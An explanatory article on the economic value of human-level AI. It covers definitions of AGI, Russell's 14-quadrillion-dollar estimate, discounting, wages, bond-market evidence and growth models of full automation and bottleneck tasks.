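# The economic value of human-level AI, and whether the pressure to automate all work can be resisted

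## What do "human-level AI", "economic value" and "automating all work" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially every task people do for pay, at least as well as a skilled person. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the goal back to the years around the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which historians often treat as the start of AI research. The current scale of investment in it is new. A machine that could do any job could take over most paid work, and could also produce things that would require more workers than exist. Russell estimated its value at 14 quadrillion dollars and compared that value to a magnet that pulls harder the closer one gets.

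Many people would like to keep humans in work, or at least slow automation, but it is not obvious that they can while firms and states compete for the economic gains. Economists and AI researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different views of how economies work and partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

### Definitions of human-level AI

Russell's definition, the broadest in common use, covers machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". He leaves out sentience because he thinks competence is what matters. His examples include both software agents and physical robots, which between them could build bridges, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach a child to read. He also says that such systems would by definition work at much lower cost than people. This condition matters because a robot that matched a plumber's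 skill but cost ten times a plumber's wage would not replace any plumbers.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to measure "most", which could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and each measure would give a different date for the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's wording also varies. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, and *Our principles*, by its chief executive Sam Altman (2026), restates the mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit without defining the term.

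Economists tend to define human-level AI by cognitive ability. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define AGI as "the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans". They treat robotics separately and describe its progress as slower. Their main results also require machines to replace labour closely enough for capital to drive growth without more workers. They call AI that meets this condition transformative AI.

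A hospital nurse on a night shift reads charts, works out doses, decides which patients need a doctor and writes everything up. She also puts in drips, turns patients over and sits with those who are frightened. AGI in Trammell and Korinek's sense could do the first group of tasks and perhaps none of the second, so the hospital would still need somebody in the room, possibly with less training and taking instructions from software. Russell's machines could do the whole shift. OpenAI's charter leaves unclear how much of it AGI could do. If office work alone made up "most" economically valuable work, the company could announce AGI before a machine had taken over any nursing tasks.

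Even Russell's definition describes what machines can do, not what hospitals would use them for. Some patients may want a person at the bedside however good the machine is. Korinek, in work cited by the growth review, conjectures that demand for human workers may survive in services such as childcare, where customers value authentic human connection. Russell expected many traditional jobs to disappear quickly unless legislation reserved particular roles for people. Full automation, in which machines can do all work at a cost that makes them worth using, therefore leaves open whether anybody still chooses to pay a human.

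### How capable AI is in late 2026

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs and its mathematical library, certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who found the proof, wrote that the company's model Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best system completed 41.3% of projects to a professional standard on 10 November (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026), up from 2.5% when the test was introduced thirteen months earlier (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen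 Huang, said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. In November, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to a still larger claim by Elon Musk by saying that machines cannot yet drive everywhere a person can, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does untaught (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

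Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. LeCun's objection applies to AGI in Russell's sense but barely to a definition limited to cognitive tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick used an even narrower standard, which requires an AI to be as good as most experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there, and added that his standard leaves out most actual jobs, because computer work is only one part of them. The freelance test has the same limit, since it includes no manual work, conversations with clients or assignments that run for months. Human-level AI that could automate all work, including manual work,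 has therefore not arrived, but reasonable people can dispute whether AI that meets the computer-only standard is close or already here.

### Four things called value

Suppose a family pays a translator 100 dollars to put some old letters into English. Then an AI system appears that does the job equally well and costs 5 dollars to run. Who gets the 95-dollar difference depends on the market.

If several companies offer such systems, competition pushes the price down towards 5 dollars and the family keeps nearly all of the 95. If only one company has a good system, it can charge 99, and the family saves one dollar. A translation agency that pays 5 dollars for the AI and still charges the family 100 keeps the 95 as profit. A government can tax any of them and spend the money on something else. The translator gets none of the 95 dollars in any of these cases, unless she owns shares or the government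 gives her money.

Whether the economy is now 95 dollars richer depends on what the translator does with her free day. The family gets the same translations as before, but the job now uses 5 dollars' worth of chips and electricity instead of her time. If she spends the day on something worth 100 dollars to somebody else, total output rises by 95 dollars. If she finds no other work, output does not rise, and the 95 dollars are part of her former earnings that other people now have.

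The first of the four values is added GDP, the increase in gross domestic product, which is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians adjust GDP for price changes, so a translation still counts as one translation when its price falls from 100 dollars to 5. GDP grows only if the translator goes on to do other work, or if people buy translations they would not have bought for 100 dollars.

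Human welfare is different from GDP. Imagine a second family that would have paid up to 40 dollars. At a price of 5 dollars it places an order and is 35 dollars better off by its own estimate, but GDP includes only the 5 dollars it paid. GDP also leaves out the translator's loss of a craft she was good at, and it counts 95 dollars the same whether the money is in a poor household or a shareholder's account. Russell raised a larger worry, which national accounts would also miss, that a society whose machines do everything may gradually weaken as people lose the incentive to learn.

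Investors care mostly about AI companies' revenue, which in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 99 dollars. This revenue is a poor guide to the other quantities. Fierce competition can leave AI companies with little revenue from a technology that is very valuable to everyone else, and a monopolist's large revenue may consist mostly of money that translators used to earn. Current revenue also doesn't determine what the technology will be worth later. Altman, for example, acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was still relatively small.

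The fourth value, net present value, adds up gains over time. People count a dollar next year for less than a dollar now, because they could invest today's dollar in the meantime and because the future is uncertain. A discount rate r expresses how much less. If a gain of G dollars arrives every year for ever, starting a year from now, its worth today is

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + G/(1 + r)³ + … = G/r.

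A saving of 95 dollars a year is thus worth 1,900 dollars today at a discount rate of 5%, and 4,750 at 2%. If the gain grows at a yearly rate g, the formula becomes G/(r − g). This holds only while g is smaller than r, and the result rises steeply as g approaches r. With a 5% discount rate and 3% growth, the same first-year saving is worth 4,750 dollars. If the whole stream starts ten years later, its value at 5% without growth falls from 1,900 dollars to about 1,170. Russell's 14 quadrillion is a figure of this type. It combines all future years into one sum and should not be read as a yearly income.

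### Wages, growth and augmentation

The wage bill is the total that workers receive in a year, whether in a firm, a country or the world. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Trammell and Korinek point out that in industrial countries the labour share has stayed roughly constant over the long run, and so has the growth rate of output per person. Economists call these patterns the Kaldor facts, after the economist who described them in 1957. As long as they hold, the wage bill rises roughly in proportion to output, so workers as a group earn more when the economy grows.

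Full automation could raise income without raising wages, because the wage bill is the labour share multiplied by income. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, so workers receive 60. If income grows tenfold while the labour share drops to 6%, workers still receive 60. They would receive 30 if the share dropped to 3%, and 120 if it dropped to 12%. This is why the growth review can be confident that full automation would raise growth and shrink the labour share, but not whether wages would rise or fall.

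Estimates of AI's effect also differ in whether it changes the level of output or its growth. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which the economy grows at its old rate, while a growth effect raises the rate itself. Technology has raised the productivity of labour in rich countries by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If an economy starts at 100 and grows at that rate, a one-time gain of 10% brings it to 134 after ten years. Raising its growth to 3% instead also brings it to 134. After fifty years, however, the economy with the one-time gain stands at 296 and the one with faster growth at 438. A decade of good data could therefore be consistent with either effect, which is one reason people looking at the same early figures make such different long-run forecasts.

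Automation differs from augmentation, in which a machine makes a worker more productive without replacing her. The Remote Labor Index measures automation strictly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that human evaluators compare the AI's finished product with a paid professional's, and a project counts only if the AI's work is at least as good. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average. An AI that did 28 of those hours well and left the last one to a human would get no credit, though it would be very useful. Mollick encountered the same distinction when he asked a model for a complete business that would need almost none of his time. He doubted that the model could run the business alone, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make it a real venture.

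However, augmentation can also hurt workers. If software triples every translator's output but cheaper translation only doubles demand, a third fewer translators will be needed, even though no machine does the whole job by itself.

### Stopping, delaying and shaping

To resist the automation of work can mean to stop it, to delay it or to shape it.

Stopping means permanently reserving work for people, even after machines could do it more cheaply. The strongest evidence on whether this is possible would be cases where a society long refused a profitable technology, especially where the refusal lasted despite competition from places that adopted it. The scale of the claim also matters, because a law that reserved nursing for people would stop automation in that occupation while the rest of the economy continued to automate.

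Delay changes when work is automated. To assess it, we would need to know how long firms take to adopt a machine after it becomes good enough, and whether they take longer where a tax or rule discourages adoption. For AI development itself, we would need to know whether a pause at one company slows the whole field or only lets a rival take the lead. Delay can allow time for retraining or safety work, but the gains arrive later and so, after discounting, are worth less today.

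Shaping means accepting that the technology will advance and trying to influence which tasks machines take over and who gets the 95 dollars. Hollywood's screenwriters tried this in 2023 when they went on strike to demand, among other things, that AI not write or rewrite scripts. Wages, employment and the labour share would show whether such efforts work, if one could compare places that have the same technology but different policies. Trammell and Korinek doubt that steering can permanently sustain both growth and the labour share, because rising wages would eventually make it profitable to build machines for any job that machines can do. They give no date for this, so their argument is consistent with a policy that fails to stop automation but keeps most people in well-paid work for another forty years.

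## How is a value of 14 quadrillion dollars reached, and does it hold?

Fourteen quadrillion dollars, or 14,000 trillion, is about 140 times what the world produces in a year. Russell chose a living standard, worked out how much more the world would have to produce for everyone to have it, and added up the extra output over all future years. His arithmetic is correct, but it is much less clear whether AI could deliver that output, or whether the total measures what people would gain from it.

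### Russell's calculation

In his Senate testimony, Russell gave only the outline. General-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable living standard, which would take roughly a tenfold increase in world GDP. He gave no discount rate there, but the inputs are in his earlier book. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, took "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile of income in the United States, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. His endnotes put that at 100,000 dollars a year in 2016, when world GDP per head was 10,133 dollars. Closing the gap would raise world GDP from 76 trillion dollars a year to 750 trillion, a gain of 674 trillion. At a discount rate of 5% he valued this gain at about 13.5 quadrillion, and the testimony's 14 appears to be the same figure rounded up. In round numbers:

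75 trillion × 9 = 675 trillion dollars a year

675 trillion ÷ 0.05 = 13,500 trillion = 13.5 quadrillion dollars

The target is higher than "respectable" suggests. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts GDP per head in the United States at around 85,000 dollars today. Russell's 100,000 dollars for every person, children included, is more than the average American produces now, even before adjusting for inflation since 2016. His starting point is also on the low side, because it converts currencies at market rates, and a dollar buys more in most poor countries than in America.

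World GDP has since grown to roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast. A tenfold increase from there would add 900 trillion a year. The table shows both versions of the calculation, in quadrillions of dollars, at three discount rates. In the delayed columns, the whole gain arrives 20 years later.

| Discount rate | 675 trillion a year, from next year | The same, 20 years later | 900 trillion a year, from next year | The same, 20 years later |
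|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 30 | 16.6 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 5.1 | 18 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 1.0 | 9 | 1.3 |

The results range from $1 quadrillion to $30 quadrillion, and most of that range comes from the discount rate and the delay. Russell says little about either in his argument, but he did consider a gradual start. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) gave a value of $9.4 quadrillion if the technology phases in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty.

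The 900 trillion dollar figure is arguably too high, since multiplying a larger GDP by ten also raises the target. If we keep the target at 100,000 dollars a head for 8 billion people, the world needs to produce 800 trillion dollars a year, which is 700 trillion more than it produced in 2023. At a 5% discount rate, that annual increase has a present value of 14 quadrillion dollars.

Russell's calculation also assumes that GDP would stay at 75 trillion dollars forever without AI, and that with AI it would jump to 750 trillion and stay there. If GDP grew at 2% a year in both cases, the gap would widen and its value would be 675/(0.05 − 0.02), or 22.5 quadrillion. If GDP grew only in the case without AI, it would slowly catch up, and the value of the gap would be 12.5 quadrillion.

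### The world's wages

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, uses a narrower measure, total wages. It describes its potential market as the wages paid each year, which it puts at around 18 trillion dollars in the United States and 60 trillion worldwide (company website, quoted in Dyos (2025), *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). If worldwide wages stayed at 60 trillion dollars a year forever, they would be worth 1.2 quadrillion today at a 5% discount rate, about an eleventh of Russell's figure.

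The two estimates differ because Mechanize counts what employers pay for work that people already do, while Russell also counts work that nobody does today. One of his examples is private tutoring, which teaches children far better than a classroom but costs more than most families can afford. Mechanize's measure would exclude a machine that tutored a child who had never had a tutor, because the machine would replace nobody's wages.

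However, the wage bill also includes money that would not be new output. If the displaced workers found no other work, the 60 trillion dollars, minus the cost of the machines, would move from workers to customers and owners, like the translator's 95 dollars. Besiroglu expects people to earn more in roles that AI cannot perform, which would leave part of the 60 trillion with workers.

### Could AI deliver the output, and at what cost?

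Russell set tenfold GDP as a goal, and the calculation doesn't show that AI would reach it. In *Human Compatible*, he says that these are "made-up numbers" unless one has some idea of how AI could raise living standards. He expects AI to do so by multiplying what each worker produces. For example, ten people could manage a thousand self-driving taxis, so each would provide a hundred times as much transport as a driver does now. He expects similar savings in building the cars and extracting the raw materials. This would require much wider use of existing inventions, but no revolutionary new ones. Output per person has risen tenfold before, but that took from 1820 to 2010.

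The taxi example shows how much labour AI could save, but a ride also takes a car, fuel and space on the road. Cutting the number of drivers needed to a hundredth would not let a city run a hundred times as many taxis. Russell accepts that AI cannot create land or raw materials, and growth models differ in how much such scarce inputs would limit everything else.

Building and replacing machines and power stations would also use up some of the gain. GDP counts a new chip as output even if it only replaces a worn-out one. If a quarter of the extra $675 trillion a year went into this investment, people could consume about $506 trillion more a year, which is worth about $10 quadrillion at a 5% discount rate.

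Spending so far is tiny beside these numbers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of 381 billion dollars in 2025, and gives a forecast of 755 billion for 2026. Even the forecast is about a thousandth of Russell's yearly gain. But this money buys the computing power behind today's AI, so we can't infer from it what machines that grow food and build houses would cost.

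### What is the extra income worth, and to whom?

Like GDP, Russell's sum counts a dollar equally whoever receives it, though extra money matters more to the poor. Jones uses a standard formula to allow for this, in which the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's consumption. Somebody who becomes ten times richer then values an extra dollar a hundredth as much as before. If we add up these shrinking values, a rise in yearly consumption from c to 10c is worth

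c² × (1/c − 1/(10c)) = 0.9c

in today's dollars, whereas Russell counts it as 9c. His 13.5 quadrillion shrinks to 1.35. Under a milder assumption, that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to consumption, the gain is worth 2.3c and the total is 3.5 quadrillion.

Both figures treat everyone as starting from the world average. In Russell's plan, much of the gain goes to people far below that average, who would value it more. The gain would be worth less if it went to shareholders in rich countries instead.

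There is a complication, because interest rates already reflect the expectation that people will be richer later. The textbook relation is

r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. In Jones's formula θ is 2. Discounting at a market rate of 5% and also shrinking the value of later income therefore partly counts the same thing twice. Jones discounts future wellbeing by only about 1% a year, and at that rate the 1.35 quadrillion becomes about 6.7. So the correction is large, but it could be anywhere from a half to nine tenths of Russell's total, depending on how one discounts.

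If AI companies compete as in the translation example, they may keep little of the gain. Owners of scarce things would also take a share, since Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. He also warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits. Even 1% of 675 trillion dollars, however, is 6.75 trillion a year, about nine times what the five technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

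### The chance of catastrophe

Russell's calculation covers only the case in which AI does what people want, although much of his testimony concerned the danger that it would not, with human extinction as the worst outcome. A 1% chance of extinction lowers the value of human-level AI by more than 1%, because people would lose the lives they already have as well as the future gain. US government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they assess safety policies. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 100,000 dollars to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

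If we apply this value to 8 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk costs 0.8 quadrillion dollars, and a 10% risk cancels more than half of the 13.5 quadrillion. That probably overstates the cost in money, because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, but it also leaves out future generations. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that society spends far too little on AI safety.

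Russell's sum leaves out health benefits, too. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also reduced mortality.

Russell's endnotes include a much older estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes's contributions. Russell converts this to about 2,200 quadrillion dollars. Good's main reason was that AI might ensure that humanity survives indefinitely, but he later wondered whether the value should have been negative.

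### What interest rates and asset prices imply

If consumption per person rose tenfold over 20 years, it would grow by about 12% a year. With θ at 2 and impatience at 1%, the textbook relation gives a real interest rate of about 25% during the boom. People who expect to be much richer soon want to save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that fear of extinction would have a similar effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

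In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. After three more years of AI progress, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Halperin discussed why in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, an interview recorded in March 2026 and published by the Mercatus Center.

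Share prices are harder to interpret. If investors expected human-level AI, they should pay more for companies that supply it and less for companies that it could replace. But an AI company's shares can also rise because investors expect it to take business from others, even if the wider economy doesn't boom. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore studies US government bonds, whose payments have no direct connection with AI.

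In the latest version of their paper, from July 2026, they look at yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. No group of up to three releases explains the pattern. The result holds in comparisons with other kinds of news, though it isn't always statistically significant.

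So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Under the first reading, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points over 30 releases, which is hard to believe given how much companies are investing. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the magnitudes large and discuss several alternatives.

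One is that the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to fall behind. In one such model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Some indirect evidence supports the idea that it matters who benefits. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and fell around releases of closed ones. Open models may spread the gains more widely, although the two kinds of release also differ in other ways.

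Bond yields could also fall because investors have become more optimistic about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes US government bonds safer, because tax revenue rises with output while most spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add 1.3 trillion dollars to the value of the debt. The bonds would not gain this safety if Congress gave the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

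Risk is a third possible reason why interest rates are low even though expectations for AI are high. Wachter and Wachter start from the technology companies' investment plans and calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold for the spending to pay off. When they add the possibility of further jumps, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. The risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the outcome is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. Their method assumes that the companies have judged their investments correctly, so it would mislead if the spending turned out to be a bubble. Even in their most extreme scenario, which they call "singularity", output roughly triples by 2050 on the expected path, well short of Russell's tenfold increase.

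Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against an AI boom than they seemed in 2023, and falling yields are not clear evidence for one. Markets may also be wrong, and an investor who knew it would have trouble profiting. If she were sure that transformative AI was ten years away, she could bet against long-term bonds, but she would make money only when other investors adopted her view, and she would have to pay to maintain the bet until then. The profit might also come too late to be of use to her, because AI might already have made everyone rich or killed everyone.

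## What would full automation do to the growth of output?

Economists who model how an economy might reach anything like Russell's tenfold output usually begin with how growth works now, when machines are of little use without people. A bakery with one baker gains a lot from its first oven and less from a second, but nothing from a fifth, because the baker has no time to fill it. A country can likewise save part of its output each year to build machines, but it can't build workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before.

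In a standard formula that gives capital a third of all income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. The next doubling requires adding twice as many machines and again raises output by 26%. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each hour of work more productive. Trammell and Korinek explain that inventors concentrated on this because labour was the scarce input, so inventions that made it more productive tended to pay best.

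### Machines that build machines

Suppose instead that a machine can do anything a worker can. Trammell and Korinek write this case, which they call perfect substitution, as

Y = AK + BL.

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A is the output one machine produces in a year, and B is the output one worker produces in a year. If it takes one unit of output to build a machine, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

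In an economy with 80 machines that each produce half a unit a year, the machines produce 40 units and workers produce 60, so output is 100 and the labour share is 60%. If people save a fifth of output, they can buy 20 new machines, which add 10 units a year. The next year, output is 110, people save 22, and the new machines add 11. Without any new inventions, output keeps growing by 10% a year, which is the saving rate multiplied by A.

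| Year | Output | Produced by workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 259 | 60 | 23% |
| 20 | 673 | 60 | 9% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 60 | 3% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 60 | 0.5% |

The labour share falls towards zero because the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays fixed. Total pay stays the same in this simplest version of the model, but it rises or falls in other versions.

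Better machines would raise growth further. If A doubled from a half to one, growth would double to 20% a year, and it would keep rising as long as A did. Inventors would have good reason to work on A, since labour would no longer hold production back. People might save less as they became richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

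Robots would still need space and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek therefore add an input that nobody can make more of and call it land. If α is the share of income that goes to all inputs other than land, output in the long run grows at

g_Y = g_A/(1 − α),

where g_A is the rate of technical progress. With a land share of 5%, α is 0.95, and technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1%/0.05, or 20% a year.

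The multiplier comes from reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more machines. Those machines raise output by another 0.95%, which pays for still more machines. The series, 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, adds up to 20. Today only capital's third of the economy can expand this way, so the same 1% of technical progress gives growth of about 1.5%. Growth under full automation depends heavily on the land share. With a land share of 10%, growth would be 10% a year, and with a share of 20%, it would be 5%.

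### Elasticity of substitution and bottleneck tasks

Whether land's share would stay at 5% depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Firms then spend less on machines relative to wages, because the fall in price outweighs the rise in quantity. At an elasticity of one, the two effects cancel out and each input keeps its share of income, as the land formula assumes. Below one, the scarce input takes a growing share and eventually limits the growth of output.

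Computers seem to fit the case where the elasticity of substitution is below one. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as a chip of the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this as one piece of evidence that cheap computing can't easily replace the other things an economy needs. They also cite studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7.

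Economic models usually treat automation task by task. A machine that can do a task can fully replace the person doing it, but one task is a poor substitute for another. Suppose that making a chair takes ten steps of equal length, and ten workers do one step each. Machines then take over nine of the steps for free. If the nine displaced workers learn the last step, all ten workers can do it, and the workshop makes ten times as many chairs. If the nine stop working instead, the workshop makes only as many chairs as before.

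The chairs are an extreme case, in which the elasticity σ between tasks is zero. For values between zero and one, if a share b of tasks becomes free and the displaced workers move to the rest, output is multiplied by

(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity between tasks | Half the tasks free | 90% free | 99% free | Share needed for tenfold output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 90% |
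| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 720 times | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times | 68% |

These figures overstate the gains from partial automation. The formula assumes that people initially do all the work, that all tasks are equally important, and that a displaced accountant is as good at the remaining work as anybody already doing it.

Partial automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If automation stopped for good at 90% of tasks, output might be 27 times as high as before, but it would then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tenth. At 100%, no task that depends on people is left to limit output, and machines build more machines. The step from 99% to 100% therefore matters more for long-run growth than all the steps before it.

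Growth can also stay steady during automation. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and there are plenty of machines, output grows at x/(1 − σ). If the elasticity σ is 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth, and automating 7% gives 10%. This is one possible explanation for why growth stayed fairly constant through two centuries of automation.

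In one special case, fast growth would not need full automation. If machines could build machines but consumer services still needed people, and the elasticity in those services were exactly one, consumption could grow quickly while workers kept a constant share of income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so much on that exact value.

### The argument from weak links

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks weak links and argue that they will hold growth down for decades, even if AI becomes extremely good at many things. Their first example is an economy with infinite software. Because software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3.

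In the model, if machines become infinitely productive at half of all human work, GDP rises by less than a fifth. That half accounts for a third of GDP and roughly corresponds to cognitive work. This result assumes that the displaced workers stop producing anything. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, GDP would rise by nearly half with no increase in the number of machines, which is a large gain but still far from tenfold.

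To gauge how quickly the remaining tasks might be automated, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks that have been essential to various American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. For US business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of subsequent productivity growth would have been lost.

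In a simulation based on these estimates, better machines raise output, and some of the output pays for research that improves the machines. If AI continues the pattern of US business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If every industry behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, it takes about 75 years before anyone could tell from the growth figures whether machines will eventually do everything.

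The historical estimates are less reliable than these numbers suggest. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machine and human progress in US business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a draft. Jones's fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk he gave. The blogger expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner, and so expects at least 30% growth by then.

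Another critique, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), concerns the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would presumably aim their research at whichever bottleneck was costing them most. The model also has no separate category for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose numbers grow as companies invest in them. Such workers could relieve the shortage of human labour that slows the simulated economy.

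These objections concern how soon machines will take over the weak links, and they don't change the arithmetic of bottlenecks. Jones (2026) makes the same distinction in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. AI that could make such decisions well would remove that bottleneck, but it would do little for tasks such as rewiring an old house.

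### Automating research

Research could speed up growth by a different route, since an idea that improves one factory can improve all of them. But new ideas seem to get harder to find as technology advances, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries. Studies that Trammell and Korinek review suggest that in the long run, 1% more research effort raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%. So if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by about 0.33% a year.

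Suppose AI takes over research while production still needs people. Better technology then raises output, and higher output pays for more artificial researchers. An initial 1% gain in technology leads to a further gain of 1/3%, then 1/9%, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. With population growth of 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Automating research alone would therefore raise long-run growth, but on this estimate it would not cause explosive growth.

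The result changes if each round of gains is at least as large as the one before. One way to get there is to automate more of production as well. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2019 that growth can explode even when neither production nor research is fully automated. In Trammell and Korinek's version of their model, the condition is

ξ/(1 − α) > β,

where α and ξ measure how much capital contributes to production and to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If we combine fully automated research with the estimate of one third, machines would have to earn more than two thirds of the income from production. In 2023 their share in US business was 42%, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. This model assumes an elasticity of exactly one between capital and labour, however, so it has no strict bottlenecks. It also has output becoming infinite at a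 finite date, which obviously can't happen. A more sensible reading is that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

The feedback may also be stronger in AI than elsewhere. The estimate of one third is an average across the economy. The figure for semiconductors is about 5, assuming that progress in that industry doesn't depend on discoveries made in others, and the figure for the efficiency of AI software seems to be above one. AI companies could also run many copies of their best system, whereas human research has had to draw on less able people as it expanded. Accounting for this difference raises the average estimate from one third to three fifths.

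Even if long-run growth needed more people, there could be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. Engineers might also learn through such a burst how to build machines for the remaining physical jobs, in which case automated research would lead to full automation.

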